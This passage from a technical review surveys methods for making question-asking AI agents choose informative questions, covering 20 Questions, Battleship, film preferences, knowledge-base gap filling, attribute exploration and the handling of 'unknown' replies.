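| No check | Keeps candidates that contradict earlier answers | 25% | 27% | 3 h 11 min |
| Reasoning | The model reasons in writing before it asks | 62% | 40% | 35 min |
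| Plain prompting | The model just asks | 45% | 30% | 26 min |

Removing the check hurt performance most. On average, scoring questions against unchecked candidates worked slightly worse than not scoring them at all. But even with checked candidates, the model succeeded little more than half as often as BED-LLM when it chose among the proposed questions by its own judgement, so language models can evidently propose good questions without being able to recognise the best one.

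BED-LLM took about 5.6 times as long as plain prompting. Nearly all the extra time went to generating candidates and estimating replies. The entropy and even-split methods also need these steps, so using the full score took no longer than using those methods. The agent can also work with few candidates. In one game, 10 candidates gave the same ranking of five questions as 85 did.

Another test supports keeping the conversation out of the fourth step, where the researchers ask a model how a given target would affect the reply. When they included the conversation in that prompt, success fell in 13 of 15 combinations of model and category.

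### Different respondents and film preferences

Using two copies of the same model makes the agent's task easier. If the model wrongly believes that some animal lays eggs, the respondent will say so, and the agent will have predicted that answer. A person is unlikely to share all of the model's errors. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran further games, still without human respondents, in which one language model asked and a different one answered. BED-LLM also did better than the alternatives in this harder test.

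The other experiment, on taste in films, used the ratings of 200 real people from MovieLens, a film-rating site. A language model turned each person's ratings into a paragraph describing their preferences, and a simulated respondent then answered questions as the person described. The agent could ask five questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above". After each answer, the agent recommended ten films, and the respondent rated each one from 1 to 5.

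BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but the gap was smaller than in 20 Questions. The advantage was clearest when the agent and the respondent were different kinds of model. Choosing questions by answer entropy did no better than plain prompting, probably because it tends to select questions whose answers are unpredictable but irrelevant.

### Training the skill into the model

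An agent that scores questions during a conversation must make hundreds of estimates on every turn. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, presents ASIG, a method that moves this work into training.

During training, the language model starts from a point partway through a game of 20 Questions and plays eight continuations. Each continuation gets a reward with two parts. The first part is the expected information gain of its first question, calculated as in BED-LLM. The second part covers three turns and gives 5 points for naming the target and −1 for any other turn. Training then makes the model more likely to produce continuations whose reward was above the average of the eight. For the first half of training, only the second part counted, because the untrained model rarely guessed.

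The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 targets in 20 categories. They then tested both models on animals and plants, two categories not used in training. Training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate. The larger model gained 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. A trained model runs as fast as an untrained one, whereas BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long in these tests.

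ASIG beat BED-LLM in two of the four combinations of model and category. With the larger model on animals, BED-LLM did worse than plain prompting, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains Choudhury and colleagues found for every model. Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation of BED-LLM and required the agent to name the target during the game instead of taking its best guess at the end. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

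It is also unclear how much ASIG improved the questions themselves. The smaller model started guessing earlier, which would raise its success rate even if its other questions were no better. The researchers left separating the effects of the two rewards to future work. The trained models' skill at 20 Questions carried over only slightly, if at all, to MediQ, a simulated consultation in which a "doctor" questions a "patient" and then answers a multiple-choice question about the case. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%.

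Other training methods use different signals. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on 20 Questions. Hartmann and colleagues describe the reward as the change in the probability that the model gives to the right target. Unlike expected information gain, this reward can favor a poor question because its answer happened to help. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to imitate a separate program that keeps explicit probabilities and always asks the question with the highest expected gain.

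### Planning ahead when replies are ambiguous

BED-LLM either keeps a candidate or discards it, but many replies only make a candidate somewhat more or less likely. For example, a patient who reports no fever may still have flu. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that keeps all candidates and adjusts their probabilities.

Their agent has the language model write a probability for each reply under each candidate. The agent then makes these probabilities less extreme, in case the model is wrong or the person replies carelessly. If the model gives a reply a probability of 0 under some candidate, receiving that reply leaves the candidate with 30% of the weight it would have had under a probability of 1. Two such replies leave it with 9%, so the candidate can still recover.

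The agent also looks two steps ahead. At each point it considers three questions and, for each possible reply, three follow-ups, which gives 36 branches when the answers are yes or no. It scores a question by assuming it will choose the best follow-up to each reply, then averaging over the replies. To save some work, it stores its estimates of how each candidate affects a reply, which do not depend on what came earlier in the conversation. It stops asking when one candidate reaches 80% probability.

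Arnould and colleagues tested the method on 20 Questions with 111 possible targets and on 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked and answered the questions. They compared their method with Uncertainty of Thoughts, a 2024 method that also plans ahead but eliminates candidates outright.

| Method | 20 Questions | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 57.7% | 27.6% |
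| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | 29.0% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, softened | 90.1% | 33.0% |
| CA-BED, yes-no questions | 82.9% | 46.0% |
| CA-BED, multiple-choice questions | 89.2% | 38.0% |

In 20 Questions, most of the benefit came from not eliminating candidates too soon. The older method did at least as well as CA-BED once the researchers made its eliminations less strict. The finer estimates mattered more in the murder mysteries, where a clue may fit several suspects to different degrees. Multiple-choice questions shortened the average game of 20 Questions from 12.8 turns to 8.8, but they did worse in the mysteries because the model struggled to write answer options that did not overlap.

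A further test weakens the case that better questions produced the gains. The researchers gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model and asked it for the solution. It solved 95% of the games and 95% of the mysteries from the plain-prompting conversations, but 86% of the games and only 43% of the mysteries from the CA-BED conversations. Arnould and colleagues suggest that plain prompting produces more direct guesses, so the transcript often contains a confirmed answer. That could explain the result for 20 Questions, but it fits the mysteries less well, because plain prompting had named the murderer in only 28% of them. In many of the mysteries, the plainly prompted model may have gathered enough information to solve the case but failed to use it.

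### When the model's probabilities are unreliable

A language model that is sure of the wrong answer gives misleading scores. If it wrongly gives one animal a 99% probability after two questions, the entropy is close to zero and no further question seems worth asking. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy calculated from a model's own probabilities stayed about the same throughout a game, when it should have fallen as answers came in.

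To fix this, they measure uncertainty by counting the candidates that remain plausible. First, they run practice games with known targets and find a threshold that the right target's probability exceeds in, say, 90% of cases. In a new game, the agent counts the candidates above that threshold, which form a conformal prediction set. Suppose the threshold is 4%, and the model gives 60% to the dolphin, 30% to the seal, 6% to the otter and less than 4% to everything else. The set then has three animals. If the model is often confident but wrong, the right animal will often have had a low probability in the practice games, so the threshold will be lower and the sets larger.

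The size of the set is related to entropy by an inequality:

H(T | answers) ≤ λ + c log₂(average size of the set)

Here T is the target, c is slightly more than the chosen 90%, and λ depends on that percentage and the number of candidates. The agent asks the question that should leave the smallest set. With 20 animals and 100 practice games, λ is about 1 bit, so even a set of one animal guarantees only an average uncertainty of at most about 1 bit. The question that lowers this limit most may not be the one that lowers the entropy most, so the method has to be justified by its results in practice. The 90% also holds only on average over conversations of a given length, not for each conversation.

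Chan and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B on 20 animals. With yes-no answers, it identified 37% of them, compared with 31% for ordinary entropy and 57% for Uncertainty of Thoughts. When the respondent could answer in full sentences, it identified 83%, in an average of 10.6 questions, compared with 65% for ordinary entropy. Allowing fuller answers helped more than changing the measure of uncertainty. With full-sentence answers, the results for ordinary entropy varied widely across the five runs, so the method's 18-point advantage is uncertain.

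The method needs practice cases with known answers, which an agent asking about something new may not have. In MediQ, it was more accurate than ordinary entropy in internal medicine and paediatrics but only about equal in neurology, which had just 36 practice cases.

### Battleship and the comparison with people

In Battleship, a player tries to sink ships hidden on a grid. An agent can work out what a question would reveal by trying it on many possible boards. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) had a language model write questions in English and translate each into a short program to calculate the question's expected information gain.

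In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), Grand, Pepe and colleagues extended this to whole games and compared language models with 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs. In each pair, the captain could ask up to 15 yes-no questions and fire up to 40 shots at an 8-by-8 grid. The spotter could see the ships and answered the questions.

The researchers added three calculations to the language models that played captain. All three used a large sample of boards that fitted what the captain had learned so far, weighted to allow for a 10% chance that any answer was wrong:

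- To choose a question, the agent took up to ten suggestions from the language model, ran each one as a program on the sampled boards and asked the one with the highest expected gain. At that error rate, the gain is at most 0.53 bits.
- To choose a shot, it fired at the square that held a ship on the largest share of the weighted boards.
- To decide between asking and shooting, it compared the best shot available now with the best shot it could expect after an answer. It reduced the second figure by 5% because the shot would come later. If the best square had a 40% chance of a hit now and could be expected to have a 50% chance after an answer, the reduced figure would be 47.5%, so the agent would ask.

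Better questions alone made little difference to the results. Choosing the best of several suggested questions increased the information gained per question by up to 0.227 bits. It also almost eliminated questions that could reveal nothing, which had made up 18.5% of those from Llama-4-Scout, a small model. But Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o improved by less than 0.03 on a targeting score from 0 to 1, which rewards hitting every ship square without wasting shots. With all three calculations, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78. Both models beat the human players in more than 80% of comparisons on the same boards.

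People asked about eight questions a game, while the weaker models used nearly all of the 15 allowed, often before firing a shot. People rarely asked questions they could already have answered, though they did not usually ask the most informative one available. They were also better than GPT-4o at answering questions that depended on earlier moves, such as "Should I keep firing up?". As spotters, people answered about 92% of these correctly, nearly the same as for simpler questions, while GPT-4o fell from 73% on simple questions to 60% on these. Having models write a program to work out the answer raised their overall accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points.

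The calculations depend on a program that can generate possible boards, which the rules of Battleship make easy to write. In *Guess Who?*, a game in which players identify a face by asking about features such as hair and clothing, the first two calculations raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 90%. In most conversations, nobody can list all the possibilities in advance, so BED-LLM uses a language model to suggest them.

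### Whether scoring still helps newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, but explicit scoring still helped two small models from 2026. In 20 Questions, CA-BED raised GPT-5.4-nano's success rate from 29% to 82% and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's from 61% to 83%.

The evidence that these methods help is weaker for larger models. Grand and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 0.72 in Battleship without help, about as well as an average human player or better. Sampling several questions and picking the best made its questions more informative, but neither this nor the calculated shots improved its play significantly. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 may already do something similar in its own reasoning. They did not test it with the third calculation because of the cost.

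*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, ask questions without a scoring program. In 20 Questions, models that asked more informative questions generally identified more targets, but models whose questions were similarly informative still differed widely in how many they identified. The researchers then gave different models the same finished conversations and asked each to name the target. Stronger models did so more often. Most models narrowed the field quickly at first but then struggled to tell the last few similar candidates apart.

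The same study used logic puzzles to test whether models can judge how much they still need to ask. The models almost always noticed that something was missing. But when a puzzle lacked two facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model picked out exactly the right facts in more than 40% of cases. They often stopped asking too soon, which did much more harm than a poor first question. When the first useful question came second rather than first, 12 of 14 models were at most five percentage points less likely to get enough information.

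Explicit calculation could help with these problems because it tracks the remaining candidates and can show when another question is still worthwhile, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether it does. There is already clear evidence that it helps cheaper models. In Battleship, Llama-4-Scout with all three calculations beat GPT-5 in two-thirds of comparisons, at about 1% of the cost.

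## How to choose which gaps in a knowledge base to ask about

In 20 Questions and Battleship, a question is useful if its answer narrows down what the agent is looking for. An agent extending its knowledge base must instead decide which missing entries to ask about, since there may be millions of them and the respondent will answer only a few questions. Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2018 for their Chinese guessing game. Their agent looks for entries that it knows little about but players are likely to know.

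### Dividing 20 questions between two jobs

For gap filling, Chen and colleagues used their smaller table, which covers the 500 most popular people and the 500 questions players had answered most often about them. Even in this table, 58% of the cells were empty. They trained agents with different numbers of questions and found that more questions led to more wins, but that 17 were enough to do well. They therefore used 17 questions for identification and three for gap filling.

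Using fewer questions for identification would leave more for filling gaps, but the agent would record more of the answers in the wrong person's row. Even when it used all 20 questions for identification, the agent guessed wrong in about one game in seven. The player confirms or rejects the guess, so an agent could discard the answers from a game if its guess was wrong, but the published procedure doesn't cover this case.

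A neural network chose the identifying questions. It learned by trial and error in simulated games, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Chen and colleagues compared it with a rule based on entropy, over 10,000 games in which all 20 questions went to identification:

| Table | Empty cells | Wins with learned questions | Wins with the entropy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people, 500 questions | 58% | 85% | 52% |
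| 10,440 people, 1,819 questions | 96% | 62% | 29% |

The entropy rule was a weaker baseline than expected information gain would have been. It calculated the average reply about each remaining person and chose the question on which these averages varied most, which ignores how noisy the replies are. At the end, it guessed the person whose row differed least from the player's replies. It didn't favour famous people, even though the simulated players chose them more often. The results therefore don't show that learning by trial and error beats calculating the expected information gain.

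### How the agent picks a gap

Once the agent has guessed the person, it draws 32 candidate questions at random from those it has not yet asked. A question's chance of being drawn is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of replies in the question's cell. An empty cell starts with three made-up replies, so its weight is 1/√3, or 0.58. A cell with 30 replies has a weight of 0.18, so the agent is 3.2 times as likely to draw the question with the empty cell. The random error in an estimated percentage also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the agent favours the cells where its estimates are least precise.

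If 58% of a person's row is empty and every other cell has 30 replies, about 26 of the 32 candidates will be empty cells. Many of those will make poor questions, such as whether Bill Gates played power forward. The agent therefore ranks the candidates by value, which Chen and colleagues define as the chance that a player will answer yes or no instead of "unknown".

To estimate value, they borrowed matrix factorisation from recommender systems, which use it to predict what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers. Each person gets a list of 48 numbers, and so does each question. The score for a cell combines the two lists:

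score = σ(h₁u₁v₁ + h₂u₂v₂ + … + h₄₈u₄₈v₄₈)

The u's belong to the person, the v's belong to the question, and the h's are weights that apply to every cell. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the u's, v's and h's until the scores match the table's pattern of filled and empty cells as closely as possible.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for business and one for sport, and both weights were 1. Bill Gates might have (2, −2), a basketball player (−1, 2) and the question about playing power forward (0, 2). The total for Gates would be −4, which gives a score of 0.02, and the total for the basketball player would be 4, which gives a score of 0.98. The numbers a program learns have no such labels, but they can separate people and questions in a similar way.

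The agent asks the candidate question with the highest score, then repeats this until it has used its three questions. After every 3,000 games, it adds the 9,000 new replies to the table and recalculates the scores.

### Uncertainty and value in the tests

To test this, Chen and colleagues removed a random 20% of the filled entries from the smaller table and gave the agent the rest. The simulated respondent kept the whole table. The researchers tracked how many entries the agent filled and how far its table was from the respondent's. For each cell, they calculated

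distance = exp(Σ aᵣ ln(aᵣ / pᵣ))

where aᵣ is the agent's probability for reply r, pᵣ is the respondent's, and the sum runs over yes, no and unknown. They then averaged the result over all cells. The distance is 1 if the two agree. If the agent has an empty cell where the respondent would say yes 90% of the time and each of the other replies 5% of the time, the distance is 2.5. A good method should lower the average distance quickly without filling a lot of worthless entries.

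An agent that drew questions by uncertainty alone filled many entries, but its distance fell slowly. One that ranked questions by value alone hardly changed its table because it kept asking about entries it already had. Drawing candidates by uncertainty and then ranking them by value filled fewer entries than uncertainty alone but lowered the distance faster. The number of candidates sets the balance, from uncertainty alone with one candidate to value alone when every question is a candidate. Of the numbers Chen and colleagues tried, 32 worked best.

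They give examples for Jay Chou, a singer, and Jimmy Kudo, a character in a Japanese animation:

| Person | Uncertainty and value | Uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Chou | Mainly a folk singer? (no) Handsome? (yes) Born in Japan? (no) | Died an unnatural death? (unknown) Likes human beings? (unknown) From a novel? (no) |
| Jimmy Kudo | Brave? (yes) From a Japanese animation? (yes) Dead? (no) | Acts in films but not on television? (unknown) Ever been a traitor? (unknown) |

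All six questions chosen by the combined method got a yes or a no, while most of those chosen by uncertainty alone got "unknown". The agent that used uncertainty alone also asked whether Jimmy Kudo was a monster, which Chen and colleagues count as a wasted question. The combined method's questions would also seem less odd to players, which matters because the game depends on people wanting to play.

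### What the value score measures

Chen and colleagues define value as the chance of a yes or a no, but they train the score on whether a cell has any recorded replies. A cell with 40 replies of "unknown" counts as a 1 in training, just like a cell with 40 replies of "yes". The score therefore predicts which questions the game has tended to ask about similar people, which is a fair guide to what players know only if the game has mostly asked sensible questions.

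Choosing cells by value alone did so badly because training pushes the scores of filled cells towards 1 and those of empty cells towards 0. An agent that follows the score will therefore keep returning to filled cells.

The mismatch could also grow as the agent plays. If it asks whether Bill Gates played power forward and the player doesn't know, the cell is no longer empty, so the next round of training treats it as a success and raises the scores of similar cells. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent stop asking about an entry after too many "unknown" replies, but this doesn't reverse the increase in other entries' scores. Training the score on the share of replies that were yes or no would fit their definition better, and other researchers have built models of unknown answers for this purpose.

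The test also favoured the score. The agent's table had about 167,000 empty cells, and the respondent had real data for only about 21,000 of them (one in eight), which the researchers had hidden. For the rest, the respondent's table was empty too, so it chose among yes, no and unknown at random. The distance for such a cell is already 1, and a single random reply raises it to 1.06. An agent that chose by uncertainty alone was therefore bound to waste most of its questions, and a score that predicts which cells have records was bound to help. The experiment shows that an agent needs some way to avoid worthless gaps, but it doesn't show that this score can identify which gaps real players can fill.

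Chen and colleagues compare the choice between uncertainty and value to a gambler's choice between slot machines that have paid out before and untried ones. Methods for that problem, such as Thompson sampling, are another way to balance uncertainty and value.

### Asking about rules instead of single facts

Chen and colleagues' agent may ask whether Jimmy Kudo is fictional even after it has recorded that he comes from an animation, because it has no rule that connects the two facts. It may then ask the same question about every other animated character. If a person confirmed once that characters from animations are fictional, the agent could fill in that cell for all of them.

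In attribute exploration, a method developed by the mathematician Bernhard Ganter, an agent asks people to check such rules. The method belongs to formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies tables of objects and their attributes. *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (Felde and Stumme, 2019) illustrates it with the sports planned for the Tokyo Olympics. If the agent asks whether every sport has both men's and women's events, an expert says no and names artistic swimming, which had only women's events. If the agent asks whether every sport with at least ten events has been part of at least eight Games, the expert says yes.

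The agent repeats four steps:

1. It looks for a rule that every object in its table obeys and that does not follow from rules the expert has already confirmed.
2. It asks the expert whether the rule always holds.
3. If the expert says yes, the agent records the rule. If not, the expert names a counterexample and describes its attributes, and the agent adds it to the table as a new row.
4. It stops when it can find no more such rules.

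Under a rule, any object with certain attributes (the premise) also has certain others (the conclusion). The agent tries smaller premises before larger ones that contain them. For each premise, it proposes the largest conclusion that fits the table, so that a single yes confirms as much as possible.

Suppose an agent's table has four animals and three attributes:

| Animal | Has feathers | Flies | Lays eggs |
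|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penguin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bat | No | Yes | No |
| Dog | No | No | No |

Both of the egg-laying animals in the knowledge base have feathers, so the agent asks, "Does every animal that lays eggs have feathers?" The expert says no and names the frog, which lays eggs but has no feathers and doesn't fly. The eagle is now the only animal in the knowledge base that flies and lays eggs, and it has feathers, so the agent asks, "Does every animal that flies and lays eggs have feathers?" The expert says no again and names the butterfly. Finally, the agent asks, "Does every animal with feathers lay eggs?" The expert says yes.

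After these three questions, the agent has nothing left to ask. The bat already shows that not all flying animals lay eggs, and the penguin shows that not all feathered animals fly. The expert has confirmed that feathered animals lay eggs, so the agent doesn't need to ask whether feathered animals that fly do too. If someone later adds a robin to the table and records only that it has feathers, the agent can fill in that it lays eggs.

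If the expert had answered the first question with the butterfly instead of the frog, the same row would also have ruled out the second rule, and the agent would have needed two questions instead of three.

### What the agent is sure to learn

*Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021) explains that at the end of an exploration, every true rule about the chosen attributes follows from the rules the expert confirmed, and the table has a counterexample to every false one. *A General Form of Attribute Exploration* (2012) proves that an expert who confirms a set of rules will also confirm everything that follows from them, so the agent can safely skip asking about those rules.

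Chen and colleagues' method has no comparable guarantee, but the guarantee for attribute exploration covers only rules without exceptions. The agent in the example cannot record that most birds fly, and its table still lacks nearly every animal. The guarantee also requires the expert to answer every question correctly.

*Completing Description Logic Knowledge Bases using Formal Concept Analysis* (Baader, Ganter and colleagues, 2007) adapted the method to description logics, a family of formal languages for knowledge bases that contain both general rules and facts about individuals. In Ganter's original method, a blank cell means that the object lacks the attribute, but a fact missing from a description-logic knowledge base may still be true. If the knowledge base records that a kiwi has feathers but not whether it lays eggs, the kiwi isn't a counterexample to the rule that feathered animals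 lay eggs, because it may well lay them.

The program by Baader and colleagues accepts an individual as a counterexample to a rule only if the knowledge base implies that the individual breaks the rule. Before asking the expert about a rule, the program checks whether it already follows from the knowledge base. Baader and colleagues proved that this procedure always finishes and leaves the knowledge base complete, meaning that it implies every true rule about the chosen attributes and refutes every false one.

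They began testing the program with biologists on a knowledge base about human protein phosphatases, a family of enzymes. Answering one question can take a lot of work, since the biologist may have to search the literature or even run an experiment. The biologists sometimes made mistakes, and the program had no way to correct one without starting again.

Such mistakes do more harm here than in the guessing game. If the expert in the animal example wrongly confirms that all egg-laying animals have feathers, the agent records that frogs and crocodiles have feathers and never asks about the rule again. In the guessing game, a mistaken reply affects only one cell, and later players can outvote it.

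### How many questions a complete set of rules takes

Baader and colleagues show that their method asks the fewest possible questions that the expert answers with yes. The number the expert answers with no depends on which counterexamples the expert chooses. Some series of counterexamples always keeps that number to a minimum, but an expert cannot be expected to find it.

Even the minimum can be very large. Thirty attributes give more than a billion possible premises, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of attributes. *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2018) points out that the number of questions can also be exponential in the number of rules the agent ends up with, because the agent may need very many counterexamples to rule out false rules.

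The smallest complete set of rules for a well-known dataset of 101 zoo animals, each described by 15 attributes, has 141 rules. An agent that started with no rules would need the expert to confirm all 141 and to supply counterexamples, but this may still be less work than filling in about 1,500 cells one by one. For another well-known dataset, which describes 699 breast cancer cases by nine measurements and a diagnosis, the smallest complete set has 10,739 rules, more than the roughly 7,000 values in the data.

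Many of these rules are of little use. For example, one rule from the zoo data is that any venomous animal that breathes and can fly also has hair, has six legs and lays eggs. This is true of the few insects in the collection, but asking an expert about it would waste their time. Borchmann and colleagues conclude that a complete set of rules is rarely useful for real data.

They therefore developed a version that finds a set of rules that is probably close to complete. The number of questions no longer grows exponentially, but it is still far too large for a person to answer. On the zoo data, the program found 24 rules after asking a simulated expert 59,852 questions. With much stricter settings, it found 95 rules after more than 53 million questions. A method like this is practical only if another program or a database can answer the questions.

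### Experts who do not know the answer

Peter Burmeister and Richard Holzer extended the method to experts who sometimes say "I don't know". As Felde and Stumme describe it, the expert can leave question marks in the description of a counterexample. If the expert doesn't know whether a rule holds, the agent asks which parts of the conclusion are in doubt and accepts the rest.

For each part the expert is unsure about, the agent adds a fictitious counterexample to its table. Suppose the expert doesn't know whether every animal with feathers lays eggs. The agent invents an animal that has feathers and does not lay eggs, and puts a question mark under "flies". The invented animal stops the agent from asking the same question again, without committing it to either answer.

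When the exploration ends, the agent has lists of confirmed rules, real counterexamples and fictitious counterexamples. The fictitious ones show which questions are still open. If someone else can answer those questions, the agent will have everything a perfect expert could have told it. The method still assumes that every answer is correct, and it cannot use an answer such as "I'm 80% sure".

Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, show how much depends on the expert. They replaced the human expert with a small language model that answered questions about ataxias, rare diseases that affect movement. The program might ask whether every disease that causes ataxia, tremor and a shrunken cerebellum also causes slurred speech. The language model searched short descriptions of the diseases for a counterexample, checking up to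 ten candidates. If it found none, the program accepted the rule.

Three models each answered between 115 and 444 questions. Yang and Lee then checked the accepted rules they could against a table compiled by specialists, and only 16% to 27% of those rules held. One likely reason is that the program accepted a rule whenever the model failed to find a counterexample, which is much weaker evidence than a specialist's confirmation. The descriptions also often left out symptoms listed in the specialists' table.

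GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, did better as the expert. Its rules scored 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy and coverage, compared with 0.22 to 0.30 for the small models. But it had no disease descriptions to search, and it explored only 15 diseases and 30 symptoms, so the comparison isn't exact.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini fill in a table of 122 diseases and 160 symptoms cell by cell, which took 19,520 questions and cost 38 cents. 91% of the rules read from the finished table were right, but they covered only about a third of what the specialists' table implied. Choosing questions carefully matters much less at that price, but it still matters with human experts, who would not answer 19,520 questions.

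### Choosing questions by the shape of a knowledge graph

Attribute exploration needs a fixed list of attributes and an expert willing to answer many questions. In ordinary conversation, people bring up new subjects, and the agent has to find a gap that fits what they have just said. The agent in *Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations* (Baez Santamaria, Wang and Vossen, 2024) does this with a knowledge graph, in which entities such as people and cities are points and the relations between them are links. The graph also records who made each claim, how certain they were and whether they affirmed or denied it, so it can hold contradictory claims.

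After each statement from the user, the agent searches the part of the graph around the new claim for eight kinds of pattern. Some are gaps, as when the user mentions Karla and the agent has a rule that people are born in countries but no country of birth for her, which it can then ask for. Others are conflicts, as when one user says that Karla lives in Paris and another has denied it. The agent can also look for things that two entities have in common or comment on how much it trusts the user.

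A neural network learns which pattern to respond to. Its reward depends on how a measure of the whole graph changes from one turn to the next, so users don't have to rate the conversation. Learning stabilized for five of the eight measures the researchers tried, including the total number of triples and the average number of links per entity, but not for the three that were ratios, such as conflicts per claim.

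The agents learned different habits depending on the measure. The one rewarded for the total number of triples mostly asked questions, while the one rewarded for links per entity preferred to repeat known facts and see whether the user agreed. But their graphs ended up much alike. After a test conversation, the five agents had between 4,076 and 4,222 triples, and none had the highest value on the measure it was trained on. The agent rewarded for links per entity had the lowest average number of links. The printed formula may explain part of this, because it divides the old value by the new one, which would penalise growth, but it may be a misprint.

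The test also made it hard to tell good questions from bad ones. The simulated users answered from a database about the Harry Potter novels, and if they had no answer to a question, they offered a random fact. An agent rewarded for collecting facts could therefore gain from a question that nobody could answer. Real users would be more likely to say they didn't know or to change the subject. The agents also exchanged triples with the users instead of sentences, so the experiment did not test whether the agents could put their questions into words.

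### Gaps that matter for a task

A larger graph isn't always more useful. An agent that has to find Mary's toy gains nothing from learning where Tim's toy is, even if it is uncertain where that toy is and someone knows the answer. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by giving their agent a notebook that starts with the task. Each reply connects to the notes that share enough words or phrases with it. The agent reads only the notes connected to the task, and it can use only nouns and adjectives from those notes in its next question. If it learns that Mary's toy is in the red box, it can then ask about the red box. This keeps the number of possible questions small, but it could prevent the agent from asking a useful question whose words have not yet come up.

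Recent systems built on language models also use the task to determine which gaps matter, though many search before they ask a person. The survey *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes agents that check after each search whether they have enough evidence for the task. If not, the agent can reword the search, follow a different branch of the graph or ask the user for clarification. For example, if a question about savings rates requires one more bank's rate, the agent searches for that rate.

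*SearchArt* (2026) presents an agent that extends a knowledge graph by finding gaps in it and searching the web to fill them. The agent favours uncommon facts over ones that many pages repeat. This is nearly the opposite of what Chen and colleagues recommend, since few players could answer a question about an uncommon fact. An agent can search the web for obscure facts because a failed search does little harm, but an agent that can ask only three questions per game needs ones that players can probably answer.

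## What to do when the answer is “unknown”

Even an agent that picks its questions well will sometimes hear "I don't know". Suppose an agent is building a knowledge base about schools and asks a caretaker what year the school got its boiler. The caretaker may have started the job last month. A fire may have destroyed the only records, so nobody can find out. The school may have no boiler, because a factory next door heats it. The caretaker may be unsure whether the question covers the burner an engineer fitted in 2019. Or the caretaker may know the year but not want to give it, because the school is suing the boiler's supplier.

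The agent should treat each of these replies differently:

| Why there is no answer | What the agent should record | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent does not know | This caretaker does not know the year | Ask about something else, or ask someone else |
| Nobody knows | The year is probably lost, and why | Stop asking |
| The question does not apply | The school has no boiler | Drop all its questions about the boiler |
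| The question is unclear | Which wording failed | Reword the question |
| The respondent will not say | The caretaker declined to answer | Not press the caretaker |

Only "the school has no boiler" settles the entry, because it is a fact about the school. In the other cases the year is still missing, but the agent has learned something about the respondent, the records or its own wording. The agent should store this next to the empty entry. Otherwise the entry will look as if nobody had asked about it, and the agent may ask the same caretaker the same question again. Survey researchers commonly use separate codes for "don't know", "not applicable" and "refused" for similar reasons.

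People who say "I don't know" rarely explain why, so the agent may need a short follow-up, such as "Would anyone else know?" A reply can also be adequate without supplying the requested information. *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026) grades replies in simulated medical conversations on whether they are adequate and, separately, on how much of the requested information they supply. If someone asks what a scan showed and hears that the results will arrive on Friday, the reply is adequate but supplies none of the findings. An agent needs both grades because it has no reason to repeat the question today but still lacks the result.

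### Why “unknown” is not “no”

Many databases treat anything they do not contain as false, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. This works for a railway timetable, because a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but not for a knowledge base with gaps. Suppose ten players say they don't know whether a minor actor comes from Japan, and the agent stores each reply as "no". By the counting method of the Chinese guessing game, the agent is now 85% sure that the actor is not from Japan, although nobody has given it any evidence of that.

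Counting "unknown" as "no" creates an error that is hard to notice afterwards. An agent that looks for uncertain cells will skip the cell because it seems well filled. If the question was whether an actor is Japanese, an agent that looks for rules will count the actor as a counterexample to any rule that implies the actor is Japanese. More replies make the error worse, since each further "unknown" makes the agent surer of its "no". The errors don't cancel out across the table, because people say "unknown" mostly about obscure people. The table will gradually fill up with false "no" entries about where those people come from and what they have done.

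Some medical benchmarks have simulated patients that treat missing information as a "no". In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), the simulated patient should say "don't know" if the case notes cannot answer a question, but "No" if the question is about a symptom that the notes leave out. A note may leave out fever because the patient had none or because nobody took a temperature. The "No" rule gives the doctor agent clearer answers, and it may often be right, but an agent trained on such replies could learn to trust denials that no patient made. The patient in *MeDxAgent*, a 2026 study by Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, instead says "I don't know" whenever the case description doesn't contain the answer.

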